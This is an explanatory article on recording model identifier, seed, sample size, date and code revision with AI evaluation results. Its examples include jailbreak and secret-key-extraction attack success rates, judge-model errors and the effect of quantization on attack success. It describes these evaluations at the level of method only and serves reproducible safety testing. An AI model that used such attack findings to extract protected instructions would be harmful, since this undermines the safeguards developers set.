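# Why AI evaluation results are stored with model identifier, seed, sample size, date and code revision

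## What an evaluation result is and what it takes to reproduce it

Researchers evaluate a language model by giving it a set of tasks, scoring its responses and averaging the scores. In security work the tasks are often attacks, meaning prompts that try to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The average is called the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a person or a program scored as successful. Other authors copy these rates into their own comparison tables, usually with little of the original context.

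A reader who sees only the row "GPT-4, attack success rate 8%" cannot tell which version of GPT-4 was tested, since OpenAI has served several since March 2023. The reader also cannot tell which attack prompts the evaluator used, what the settings and system prompt were, who decided that a response counted as a success, or how many times each prompt was tried. The 8% may mean 4 successes in 50 attempts or 400 in 5,000, and the evaluation may have been run in 2023 or last month.

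The number of responses sampled per prompt can by itself create a large gap in success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with 31% got one response per prompt, while the method with 89% drew 392 and a classifier picked the most promising one for scoring. If a single response succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 392 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, so the gap doesn't show which attack is better. The same team reviewed other studies of such attacks and found that definitions of the success rate were frequently ambiguous and that the accompanying code often didn't include its calculation.

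Five recorded fields supply much of the missing information. The model identifier specifies which system was tested. The seed, a number that starts a pseudorandom generator, determines the random draws in the evaluator's own software. The sample size, n, is the number of scored trials. The date records when the model was called, which matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name. The code revision identifies the program that built the prompts and computed the score. It is usually the hash that the version-control program Git assigns to a specific state of the source files. The five fields don't separately list the prompts, the judging rule or the number of attempts per prompt. These are normally in the code or its configuration files, which is a good reason to commit those files too.

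An evaluation row here means one reported score for one model on one task in one configuration. The reproducibility bundle is the record stored with such rows, containing the five fields and, where possible, the prompts, outputs and judgements. The term has no standard definition, and "bundle" means different things in different papers. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), the "result bundle" holds what a reader needs to recompute the statistics, but not the trained models. The "public bundle" of *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026), a study of small training runs, contains source snapshots, summaries and a manifest that maps each table to its data. *SpatialBench-UC* (2026), which concerns image generators, has a "benchmark bundle" of hashed prompts, frozen outputs and per-sample scores. Other writers use "manifest", "audit record" or "run log", and *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak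 and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a reporting standard.

### From item to score

The harness is the program that runs an evaluation. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe the stages of their widely used harness, lm-eval: a data source, a prompt format, a request to the model, post-processing of the output and a metric. An attack evaluation usually adds a judge. Suppose the 8% row came from 100 harmful requests, and the evaluator sent each one to the model five times.

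The harness first builds a prompt from an item, here one of the 100 requests. It fills in a template, perhaps adds worked examples or standing instructions (the system prompt), and applies the attack's changes to the wording. The code revision matters here because the code determines the prompt style, which can change the score considerably. Biderman and colleagues gave the model Mistral-7B the same science questions in two common prompt styles, and it scored 50.1% with one and 72.4% with the other. The seed also matters here if the harness shuffles the items or draws a random subset of them.

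The harness then calls the model. How precisely the model identifier and date establish which model answered depends on where the model runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so an evaluator can keep a copy and identify it exactly. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) lists eight such models by repository and commit hash, which together identify the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer that splits text for the model. A hosted model runs behind a provider's interface, or API. The evaluator can exchange text with it but cannot inspect the weights or the serving software, and so can record only a name and the time of the call.

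Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, and the same weights can produce different results under different providers or engine versions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a proposed shared format for evaluation results, records whether a result came through a hosted API or a local engine.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The logits are first divided by a setting T, the temperature, so a token v with logit l_v gets a probability proportional to exp(l_v / T). A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top token, and software given a temperature of zero usually just takes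 that token, which is called greedy decoding. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation. At temperatures above zero, each token is drawn at random, so the output depends on the seed here too, if the evaluator can set one. At temperature zero there is no random draw, but the output can still differ between calls.

The next step is to score the response. For a multiple-choice question, the harness extracts the answer, say the letter C, from the text and compares it with the key. Compliance with a harmful request is harder to recognise, so evaluators use a human, a text-matching rule or a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's outputs. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, the target system L with settings φ turns a prompt P into a response R = L(P; φ), and the judge J maps the response and the prompt to 1 or 0. A judge model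 has its own identifier, date and settings, so a row that depends on one involves two systems.

The judge's errors can also create a difference between systems where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The expected measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly failed attacks counted as successes on the second.

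The last step is to average the scores. With 100 requests and five draws each, there are 500 scored responses, and 40 successes make 8%. The sample size field should record both the 100 requests and the five draws per request, because "n = 500" alone could also describe 500 different requests. The result also depends on what the harness averages. If it counts a request as a success whenever any of its five responses succeeded, the same 40 successes give anything from 8% (all of them on eight requests) to 40% (one each on forty requests).

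### Recompute, rerun, replicate

A reader who doubts the 8% can recompute the score from the stored outputs, rerun the evaluation by querying the model again with the same code, or replicate the study by repeating it with new code.

| Check | What it needs from the bundle | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Stored outputs and judgements, n, the scoring code at its revision, the seed of any random step in the analysis | None |
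| Rerun | All five fields, the items and the settings; the model itself must still be available | All of them again |
| Replicate | A description of items, settings, judge and averaging that is exact enough to build from; the original n and date for comparison | All of them again |

The usual terms are repeatability, reproducibility and replicability. Repeatability usually means that the same people get the same result again with the same set-up, but disciplines disagree about the other two. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) defines replicability as getting the same results with the same data, code and model, and reproducibility as getting similar findings with the same model on new data. A footnote adds that some disciplines swap these definitions, so a rerun with the same data, code and model may be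 called a test of either one.

Recomputing results from saved records takes little time. The analysis in *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) starts from 48 files of per-item records and a single seed, and takes about ten seconds on an ordinary processor. For *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark built on ratings of what twelve models wrote, one command re-derives every number in about a minute. How much a reader can check depends on what was saved. The per-item records of *There Is No Neutral Harness* mark each item correct or incorrect under each of 26 configurations, which is enough to redo the averaging, but checking whether the harness misread an answer requires the answer's text. The package for *The Metanym Game* includes the text, from the prompts as sent to the raw replies, and its script rescores the replies to one of the tests. The transcripts of the full runs for *Same Quantity,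 Different Answer* (2026) exceeded the archive's size limit, so a reader can regenerate the reports from the frozen records but must ask the author for the transcripts before evaluating the responses again.

When a judge model has graded the responses, anyone with its stored verdicts can recompute the score without calling a model. Sending the responses to the judge again is a partial rerun and carries the risks of a rerun.

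Rerunning a hosted model may not reproduce the original outputs. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested whether models decide job, loan and medical triage cases differently depending on the name in the file. Anyone can recompute their metrics byte for byte from the released traces, but cannot collect the same decisions again from the hosted models, because the client software exposed neither a temperature nor a seed. The *Metanym Game* package deliberately omits new queries because they cost money and give different results each time. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of whether models can predict their own behaviour, expect the hosted models they queried to change, so they treat the stored measurements as the reference for their numbers, and the protocol and code as the reference for anyone who repeats the study on new models.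 The documentation of eval_752, a small tool that exports each run as a bundle, lists the state of the provider's model among the things the export cannot capture.

A rerun that returns 9% when the stored result is 8% does not by itself refute that result. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat any single run as one draw from a distribution, and count a replication as successful when it recovers the same distribution. That seems the right standard for sampled text, but applying it requires the original record to include n, and preferably several runs, so that there is a distribution to recover.

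Many reruns fail before they produce a result. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and supplied code or data. Only five of these were complete enough to execute, and none fully reproduced the original results. Releasing the trained models helps. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* comes with scripts that recompute its result bundle from the trained models on a GPU, but the release includes only the models from seed 42. For seeds 43 to 46, a reader can recompute the statistics but would have to train the models again to regenerate the underlying results.

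Replication depends more on the description of an experiment than on its original software. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated a baseline experiment from an earlier attack study, using the study's 160 published prompts. They could not directly compare their result with the study's best result because they had not used the identical judge. They report that such problems often cannot be corrected afterwards unless the experimenters logged their data in fine detail, and that they ran new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs were not enough.

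### Why the fields belong to each row

Authors tend to give this information once, in a methods section or an appendix. That is enough for a study that tested one model in one afternoon with one version of the code. But for many tables, the evaluator adds a model two months later, fixes the answer parser halfway through, and runs the expensive tasks fewer times than the cheap ones.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, a carefully documented example, no single sample size or judge applies to the whole results table. Blandfort and Pawar queried their models between June and August 2026. They used 20 questions per subject for two of the nine evaluations, 60 items per subject for another, eight episodes per task for a simulated airline desk, and 20 samples per condition for a set of corporate misconduct scenarios. One fixed model graded all the open-ended responses except its own, which a different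 model graded. Blandfort and Pawar write the full model identity, including the reasoning setting, into every result file, and their scoring code skips any prediction whose recorded identity differs from that of the corresponding measurements.

The code version also needs to be recorded. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluations with judge models, records each run's start and end times, exact command, item counts and Git commit. The run manifests for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) also list any files with uncommitted changes when the run began. Without such a record, readers can't tell whether a table mixes results from before and after a bug fix. Batzner and colleagues describe how LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, because of a difference in the harness. Their repository keeps both scores as valid records, with metadata that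 explains the difference.

A result row can refer to a value stored elsewhere instead of repeating it. Morla and colleagues store the digest of their open-weight model, a fingerprint of the weights, once per run in a separate file, which works as long as each row leads to the right file. For hosted models, their June run logged a versioned model name. Their August runs used client software that accepts only a model tier and does not return the name of the version that answered, so those rows record only the tier. The August rows would presumably fail the test that Morla and colleagues set for outside submissions to their leaderboard. They ask for the full model identifier, the endpoint and the access date, and they reject aliases, which are names that a provider can later point at a different version.

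## The model identifier and the system behind it

"GPT-4" in the model column of a results table names a product with several versions, and OpenAI runs each version behind filters and serving software that also change. Evaluators can nearly always record something more precise.

| Level | Example | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | GPT-4 | The provider and a family of models | The version, and whether the evaluator used the API or the chat website |
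| Alias | `claude-sonnet-4-5` | The version behind the name on the day of the call | The version on any other day |
| Snapshot | `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | The weights, on the provider's word | Filters, routing, sampling code, hardware |
| Served-model string | The `model` field of a response | The model that answered that call | The same as for a snapshot |
| Repository and commit | A repository name with a commit hash | The exact files | The number format and the software that runs them |
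| Quantization level | 4-bit | Roughly, the coarseness of the rounding | The rounding method |
| Inference engine | Ollama, with its version | The program that runs the weights | Hardware and settings |

For a hosted model the list ends at the served-model string, unless the host discloses more.

### What a product name can hide

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a study of pitfalls in security research with language models, measured how much the system behind one short model name can vary. The newest model it tested dates from April 2025, so its numbers can't be applied to current systems.

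Evertz and colleagues first rebuilt a hate-speech detector from an earlier paper that had identified its model only as GPT-4. The detector gives the model a tweet, along with newly coined insults and targets, and has it answer a series of questions before deciding whether the tweet is hateful. They ran the detector with three OpenAI snapshots on the same labelled tweets. Recall, the share of hateful tweets that the detector caught, was 82.05% with gpt-4-0613, 41.03% with gpt-4-0125-preview and 61.54% with gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Precision, the share of flagged tweets that were hateful, was higher with gpt-4-0125-preview (95.52%) than with gpt-4-0613 (87.07%). These figures, and the accuracies printed beside them, are consistent with a test set of 416 tweets, 156 of them hateful. If that was the test set, the detector caught 128 hateful tweets with gpt-4-0613 and 64 with gpt-4-0125-preview.

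The newer models apparently applied a higher threshold for hate. For example, gpt-4-0613 classified a tweet crudely insulting an unvaccinated person as identity hate, while gpt-4.1 classified it as toxic only, on the grounds that it did not incite violence or hatred. Evertz and colleagues think a more tailored prompt could probably correct this, but someone who reruns the original paper's prompt on the wrong snapshot wouldn't know that it needed correcting.

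Evertz and colleagues count all three models as GPT-4 snapshots, but gpt-4.1 is a separate model with its own alias, and in their second experiment they list gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo. The halved recall is therefore a difference between two related products rather than between two snapshots of one model. A reader who sees only "GPT-4" could still be misled, because an author might shorten gpt-4-0125-preview to that.

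The second experiment compares snapshots of the same model. The evaluator puts a secret key in the system prompt, tells the model to keep it confidential, and then tries to extract it with 16 kinds of attack, making about 1,000 attempts per snapshot. An attack succeeds if the key appears in the response. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate rose from 4.63% for the November 2023 snapshot to 16.11% for the January 2024 one. The other families varied less: 9.56% and 8.05% for two GPT-4 snapshots, 1.81% to 2.31% for three of GPT-4 Turbo, and 0.10% to 1.01% for three of GPT-4o. Whether these smaller gaps exceed chance depends on the sample size. The GPT-3.5 gap is large enough that a result labelled only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could support opposite conclusions about a defence, depending on which snapshot was the baseline.

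### Aliases, snapshots and the model that answered

An alias identifies a version only if the reader also knows the date it was used and which version it pointed to on that date. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, gpt-5.6 routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol. The *Changelog* also shows that chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, appeared on 28 May 2026 and switched models on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Google changes the model behind a "latest" alias at every release and gives two weeks' notice by email.

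Old announcements are a risky basis for working out which model an alias pointed to. A forum post, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), preserves an OpenAI table stating that gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to the June 2023 snapshot and would move to the November one on 11 December. A stored response containing the served model name would be better evidence of whether the switch happened then, because the table only records the plan.

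An evaluator can't tell from the form of a name whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. The identifier claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same form but is a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot" in its changelog, although it regularly replaces the model behind that name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists gpt-6-astra as the flagship model's only available snapshot, with no dated version. An evaluator who records gpt-6-astra has used the most precise name available, but should still store the date in case OpenAI later adds a dated version.

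Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model snapshot's identifier never change, but says that other parts of the system can, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It warns that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. These parts may hardly matter in a capability test, but in an attack evaluation the safety classifiers are part of the defence under test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 includes classifiers that can decline a request, while Mythos 5 does not. An attack success rate for "Claude Fable 5" therefore measures the model and its classifiers together.

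In September 2026, OpenAI changed the system behind two model identifiers without changing the identifiers. It released gpt-6-sol and gpt-6-luna on the 22nd, and on the 25th it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how both models handled pictures. It recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. Two rows for gpt-6-sol on a visual task, one from 23 September and one from 26 September, therefore come from different systems but have the same identifier, and only the date distinguishes them.

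The model that answers may also differ from the one requested. Anthropic lets a developer name a fallback model, which answers when the first model's classifiers decline a request. In the sample code of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request goes to claude-fable-5 with claude-opus-4-8 as the fallback, and the developer has to check the usage data and stop reason in the response to find out which model produced the text. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis included all fallback answers in its scores for Fable 5. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure, and reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators found that Fable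 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and that the switch to Opus 4.8 came in the middle of a task. The system recorded the switch in a separate log event, so an evaluator who saved only the responses would have missed it.

If a classifier blocks an attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 then complies, a harness that stores only the requested model's name will wrongly record a successful attack on Fable 5. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), avoids this error by storing the name of the model that served each response. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API, and Inspect ignores it, with a warning, on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The same evaluation code can therefore produce answers from Opus on one platform and refusals on another.

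The record should therefore include the platform alongside the model name. Names can also vary within a platform: AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists openai.gpt-6-astra, us.openai.gpt-6-astra and global.openai.gpt-6-astra, which differ in how Amazon routes the request between regions. Evertz and colleagues ask authors to state whether they used the API or the web interface, since the two may apply different content moderation and system prompts. It is safest to store both the identifier sent and the one returned, unchanged, and to tidy names only in the table.

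### Commits, quantization and engines

Someone who runs an open-weight model can identify it much more precisely, because sites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish weights, keep a commit hash for every version of a model. Git computes the hash from the content, so it always refers to the same files, even if the files under the repository's name change. In 2024, for example, Microsoft updated its model Phi-3 mini under the existing name and improved its benchmark scores considerably. Microsoft published both sets of scores and documented the commit, so a reader can tell which version a paper tested, but only if the paper gives the commit too.

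Evertz and colleagues tested both Llama 2 7b and CodeLlama 7b, a related model for programming, but the list of model details in their appendix mistakenly has two rows labelled "Llama 2 7b" and none for CodeLlama. A reader can work out which row is which only by looking up the commit hashes, which differ between the two.

The commit does not specify how many bits stored each weight when the model ran. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. In a simple version, each small group of weights shares a scale s, and the software replaces each weight w with the integer q = round(w / s). When the model runs, it uses s × q in place of w. At 4 bits, the same 7 billion weights take up about 3.5 gigabytes plus the scales. There are 16 possible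 integers at 4 bits and 256 at 8 bits, so over the same range, the steps between neighbouring values are 17 times as wide at 4 bits.

Evertz and colleagues ran their secret-key attacks on three open-weight models at several quantization levels. They took the quantized models from Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models, and from TheBloke, a Hugging Face account that publishes quantized copies of other developers' models. They incorrectly call TheBloke an inference engine. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

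| Quantization | CodeLlama 7b, Ollama | CodeLlama 7b, TheBloke | Llama 2 7b, Ollama | Llama 2 7b, TheBloke | Llama 3.1 8b, Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 69.52 | 67.35 | 1.61 | 13.88 | 32.33 |
| 3-bit | 40.95 | 70.41 | 8.05 | 17.35 | 22.59 |
| 4-bit | 15.49 | 58.16 | 4.02 | 29.59 | 16.87 |
| 5-bit | 18.61 | 62.24 | 6.04 | 25.51 | 18.37 |
| 6-bit | 15.69 | 61.22 | 6.64 | 7.24 | 11.35 |
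| 8-bit | 14.29 | 63.27 | 5.73 | 6.64 | 10.04 |
| Unquantized | 18.21 | 19.39 | 6.14 | 11.22 | 21.18 |

The most striking jump in attack success is in TheBloke's CodeLlama, from 19.39% unquantized to 58.16% at 4 bits. The likelier cause seems to be some other property that TheBloke's quantized copies share, perhaps the quantization method or the template that wraps the prompt, rather than the 4-bit rounding itself. The Ollama version of the same model shows no rise at 4 bits (15.49%, against 18.21% unquantized), and TheBloke's version is as vulnerable at 8 bits, where the rounding is much finer, as at 4. The Ollama results for CodeLlama do look like damage from rounding, since the rate is very high at 2 bits, lower at 3, and about the same as the unquantized rate from 4 bits up. For Llama 2 from Ollama, however, attacks succeeded least often at 2 bits.

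The stated sample size for TheBloke's columns is 1,000 attempts per configuration, but all seven CodeLlama percentages match whole numbers out of 98 (19 of 98 is 19.39%, and 57 of 98 is 58.16%), so those runs probably had 98 scored attempts each. The increase from 19 to 57 is large even with the smaller sample.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* compared 14 open-weight models at three precisions. Most lost little accuracy at lower precision, but Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of 1,664 clinical questions correctly at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and only 65.1% at 8 bits. A reasoning model built on the same architecture fell from 94.8% to 81.3% at 4 bits and to 11.2% at 8. Both did worse at 8 bits than at 4, so the number of bits alone doesn't predict the loss. The researchers attributed the results to the model's design and the particular quantization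 scheme. Recording "8-bit" in a model column is therefore not enough. The record should include the quantization method or, better, the hash of the quantized file, which identifies both the weights and how they were rounded.

The inference engine is the program that loads the weights and computes the next token. It has versions, and it may use its own default prompt template and sampling settings. An evaluator who stores the file hash, the engine and its version, and the settings has identified an open-weight system about as well as any software can be identified. If a hosting company runs the same weights, the evaluator can't get most of this information, since the host may quantize or otherwise modify the model without changing its public name.

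### The judge and the other models in the row

A row often depends on models and other components that aren't listed in its model column. Besides the GPT-4 snapshot, the hate-speech detector has four: a program that extracts keywords, a small embedding model inside that program, a lexical database that helps to recognise new words, and gpt-4.1-mini, which identifies which keywords are insults or targets. A change in any of them alters the text that the main model receives.

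The judge model matters most, because the score is calculated from its verdicts. The detector results indicate the size of the problem, since a hate-speech detector does the same work as a judge that checks a chatbot's output for hate. Suppose a chatbot had written the 416 texts, 37.5% of which are hateful by the human labels. If the reconstructed counts are right, a judge built on gpt-4-0613 would flag 147 texts (35%), and one built on gpt-4-0125-preview would flag 67 (16%). An evaluator who pins the tested model to a snapshot but calls the judge by an alias can therefore see the reported rate of hateful output halve when the alias moves to a new snapshot, and wrongly credit the unchanged chatbot with the improvement.

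The record should also include any models that write the attacks, rephrase the prompts or moderate the output, with the same details as for the tested model.

### When an identifier still refers to the tested system

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives a formal account of what an identifier has to do. It starts from ordinary software security, where an entry in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities specifies the affected versions of a program, and a firmware audit refers to the hash of a file. These references let a later reader determine whether the system they have is the one the finding concerned, although they don't make the system secure.

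Let I be the set of identifiers and S the set of system configurations that matter for some kind of security claim. A configuration consists of the weights, system prompts, filters, tools, inference settings, serving code, hardware and routing. A resolution r maps each identifier i to a configuration r(i) in S, or to ⊥ if the identifier has no configuration. Because a hosted name can resolve to different configurations on different occasions, Ristea and Mavroudis also write r(i; c) for the configuration that i resolves to on occasion c. The resolution is stable for i over a context C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C. The context may be a period of time, a region, a group of users or a combination of these.

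A security claim is bound for use in a context C if its identifier resolves to a configuration, and to the same one throughout C. Otherwise the claim is unbound. The claim "8% of attacks succeed on gpt-4o-2024-08-06" combines two assertions, that 8% of attacks succeeded on some configuration and that anyone who uses this name in C reaches that configuration. If the second is false, the first may still be true, but nobody can use the name to check it. If a rerun then fails to reproduce the result, the original result may be wrong, the method may differ, or the system may have changed, and the identifier can't be used to tell which.

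Under this definition, whether an identifier is stable depends on what it is used for. A Git commit hash is stable over any context by construction. A Git tag, which marks a release, is stable as long as the maintainers follow the convention of not moving it. A branch is supposed to move. A provider's alias resembles a branch, and a snapshot resembles a tag whose owner promises to keep the weights fixed but reserves the right to change the rest of the system. An alias may be adequate for a comparison that one team finishes in an afternoon but useless for a safety audit that regulators will rely on for a year.

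### The test of OpenAI's fingerprint

OpenAI has offered an identifier more specific than the snapshot. Responses from its chat API can include a string called system_fingerprint, which represents the backend configuration that produced them. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* suggests sending a fixed seed and watching this string. If it changes, the outputs may differ because of changes on OpenAI's side.

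Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the string can serve as a stable reference. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, two aliases and four dated snapshots, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed, from one account and one network address. Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests. They collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 per name. The most stable name, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 distinct values, and the most common made up 18.8% of its responses. The alias gpt-4.1 returned 223 distinct values, and the most common made up 7.2%. The dated snapshot behind that alias returned 163.

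The fingerprint therefore doesn't work as an identifier for evaluation results. Even for the model name whose fingerprint varied least, two responses picked at random from the two months would have the same fingerprint less than a fifth of the time, so a reader who repeats a request cannot count on getting the fingerprint a paper reports.

Ristea and Mavroudis go further and conclude that no endpoint, including the dated snapshots, resolves stably enough. That conclusion depends on what a changed fingerprint shows. By OpenAI's definition, it shows that the serving configuration changed, but not that the weights or behaviour did. The test counted fingerprints and did not compare the answers. Two groups of servers with different hardware or software builds might have different fingerprints and give nearly identical answers, and an attack success rate measured on one would then hold on the other.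 Ristea and Mavroudis call a resolution unstable when a name leads to "materially different" configurations, but their counts do not establish that the differences are material. Totals over two months also do not distinguish a large fleet of servers that never changes from a small one that changes every week. Determining whether behaviour changed requires tests that compare outputs over time.

An unchanged fingerprint does not rule out a change in the system either. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers, so a component outside it, such as a filter, could change without affecting the value.

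With enough stored fingerprints, an evaluator could still have worked out which snapshot an alias pointed to. The alias gpt-4o and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 fingerprints, 94% of those seen for the snapshot, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed there at the time. The other two gpt-4o snapshots shared no fingerprints with any other name.

OpenAI is phasing out the system_fingerprint field. *Chat*, the reference page for the older of its two main interfaces, marks the field as deprecated, and the newer Responses interface never returns it. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through the Responses interface, so an evaluation of Astra as an agent gets no fingerprint. xAI's *Fingerprint* describes a field of the same name for the Grok models. Where a provider still returns the string, storing it with every response is easy and may help explain a discrepancy later.

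### Cryptographic attestation

The remedy that Ristea and Mavroudis consider strongest would identify a hosted model much as a hash identifies a file. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The provider runs the model inside this environment and, at start-up, commits to the weights and the serving configuration, for instance through their hashes. The hardware certifies a signing key that exists only inside the environment, and an attestation report ties this key to the specific hardware and software. The environment then signs every response with the key. An evaluator would store the report and the signed responses in the reproducibility bundle. Someone who queries the model a year later gets a new report and compares it with the stored one. If they match, the configuration is the same, and neither party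 has needed to see the weights.

Some variants replace the signature with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation used a model with a particular hash and reveals nothing else about the model. Cryptographers are still working on these proofs.

The scheme still requires the verifier to trust that the provider set up the environment correctly and operates it honestly. If that trust is justified, the provider cannot alter the signed outputs without detection, and even a new version tuned to give the old answers on known test prompts would produce a different report. A provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure could still cheat.

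The main obstacle is that serving a large commercial model this way requires suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key management system, which Ristea and Mavroudis say does not yet exist for AI systems. The provider must also take part, so outside researchers cannot currently use the method to identify a hosted model. Ristea and Mavroudis consider it most suitable for regulators, who can give providers a reason to cooperate.

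Attestation would also have one of the same problems as the fingerprint, because any change to the attested configuration produces a new report, even if behaviour stays the same. If a provider serves several configurations under one name at once, a single evaluation run might return several valid reports. Providers would have to attest the weights, the filters and the serving software separately for readers to see which had changed. A matching report can confirm a model's identity only while the provider still serves that model.

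## What a seed fixes and what stays random

A rerun with the same weights and software can return different text, because most evaluations draw the model's words at random. Evaluators store a seed so that someone else can repeat those draws. With the same seed, a pseudorandom generator produces the same sequence of numbers. Python's standard generator, for example, always begins with 0.639, 0.025 and 0.275 when the seed is 42.

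### From logits to a token

Suppose a model has received a harmful request and is about to produce the first token of its response. To keep the arithmetic short, its vocabulary has only three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well", with logits z of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function gives each token i this probability:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature T of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. "Sorry" therefore has a probability of 66.5%, "Sure" 24.5% and "Well" 9.0%.

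One standard way to draw a token is to lay these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. "Sorry" takes up the stretch from 0 to 0.665, "Sure" the stretch from 0.665 to 0.910, and "Well" the rest. The software takes the next number from the generator and picks the token whose stretch contains it.

| Setting | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" | Seed 42 (draws 0.639) | Seed 0 (draws 0.844) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
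| Logits 2, 1, 0; T = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
| Logits 2, 1, 0; T = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | "Sorry" | "Sorry" |
| Logits 1.8, 1, 0; T = 1 | 61.9% | 27.8% | 10.2% | "Sure" | "Sure" |
| Logits 2, 1, 0; greedy | not used | not used | not used | "Sorry" | "Sorry" |

The seed fixes the number drawn, but the probabilities depend on the model, the prompt and the temperature. In the first row, changing only the seed could turn a refusal into a successful attack. In the third row, the logit of "Sorry" is slightly lower, so its interval now ends at 0.619. Seed 42 still produces 0.639, which is now past that interval and gives "Sure".

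Greedy decoding never uses the random number generator, so the seed in a reported setting of "temperature 0, seed 42" has no effect on the choice of tokens.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

Greedy decoding gives the same text every time only if the same tokens have the highest logits each time. The logits can differ slightly between calls because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer normally stores a fractional number with a fixed count of significant digits, about 16 in Python. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 would take more digits than that, so the result is rounded to 10^20, and (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0. Doing the subtraction first, as in 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20), gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a script that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000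 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

Each logit is the result of many long sums, so a change in the order of addition can change it slightly. Thinking Machines found that, in normal use of language models, these changes don't come from the unpredictable order in which the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish, although engineers often blame it. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives results that match to the last bit, and no step in computing the logits adds numbers in the order in which the cores finish.

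A server processes requests together in batches, and the batch size varies. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the GPU. With a large batch, a kernel can give each core a complete sum to compute. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so an efficient kernel splits each sum between several cores and adds the partial results.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4, depending on how it groups the additions. A single core that adds from left to right gets 1,000 at every step, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000. If two cores add two numbers each, they get 1,000 and 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

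Thinking Machines shows the same effect on real hardware. Its script multiplies one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differ by up to 1,669, and the exact values are as large as about 1.7 million. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which the evaluator can neither see nor control. Servers with other kinds of processor have the same problem.

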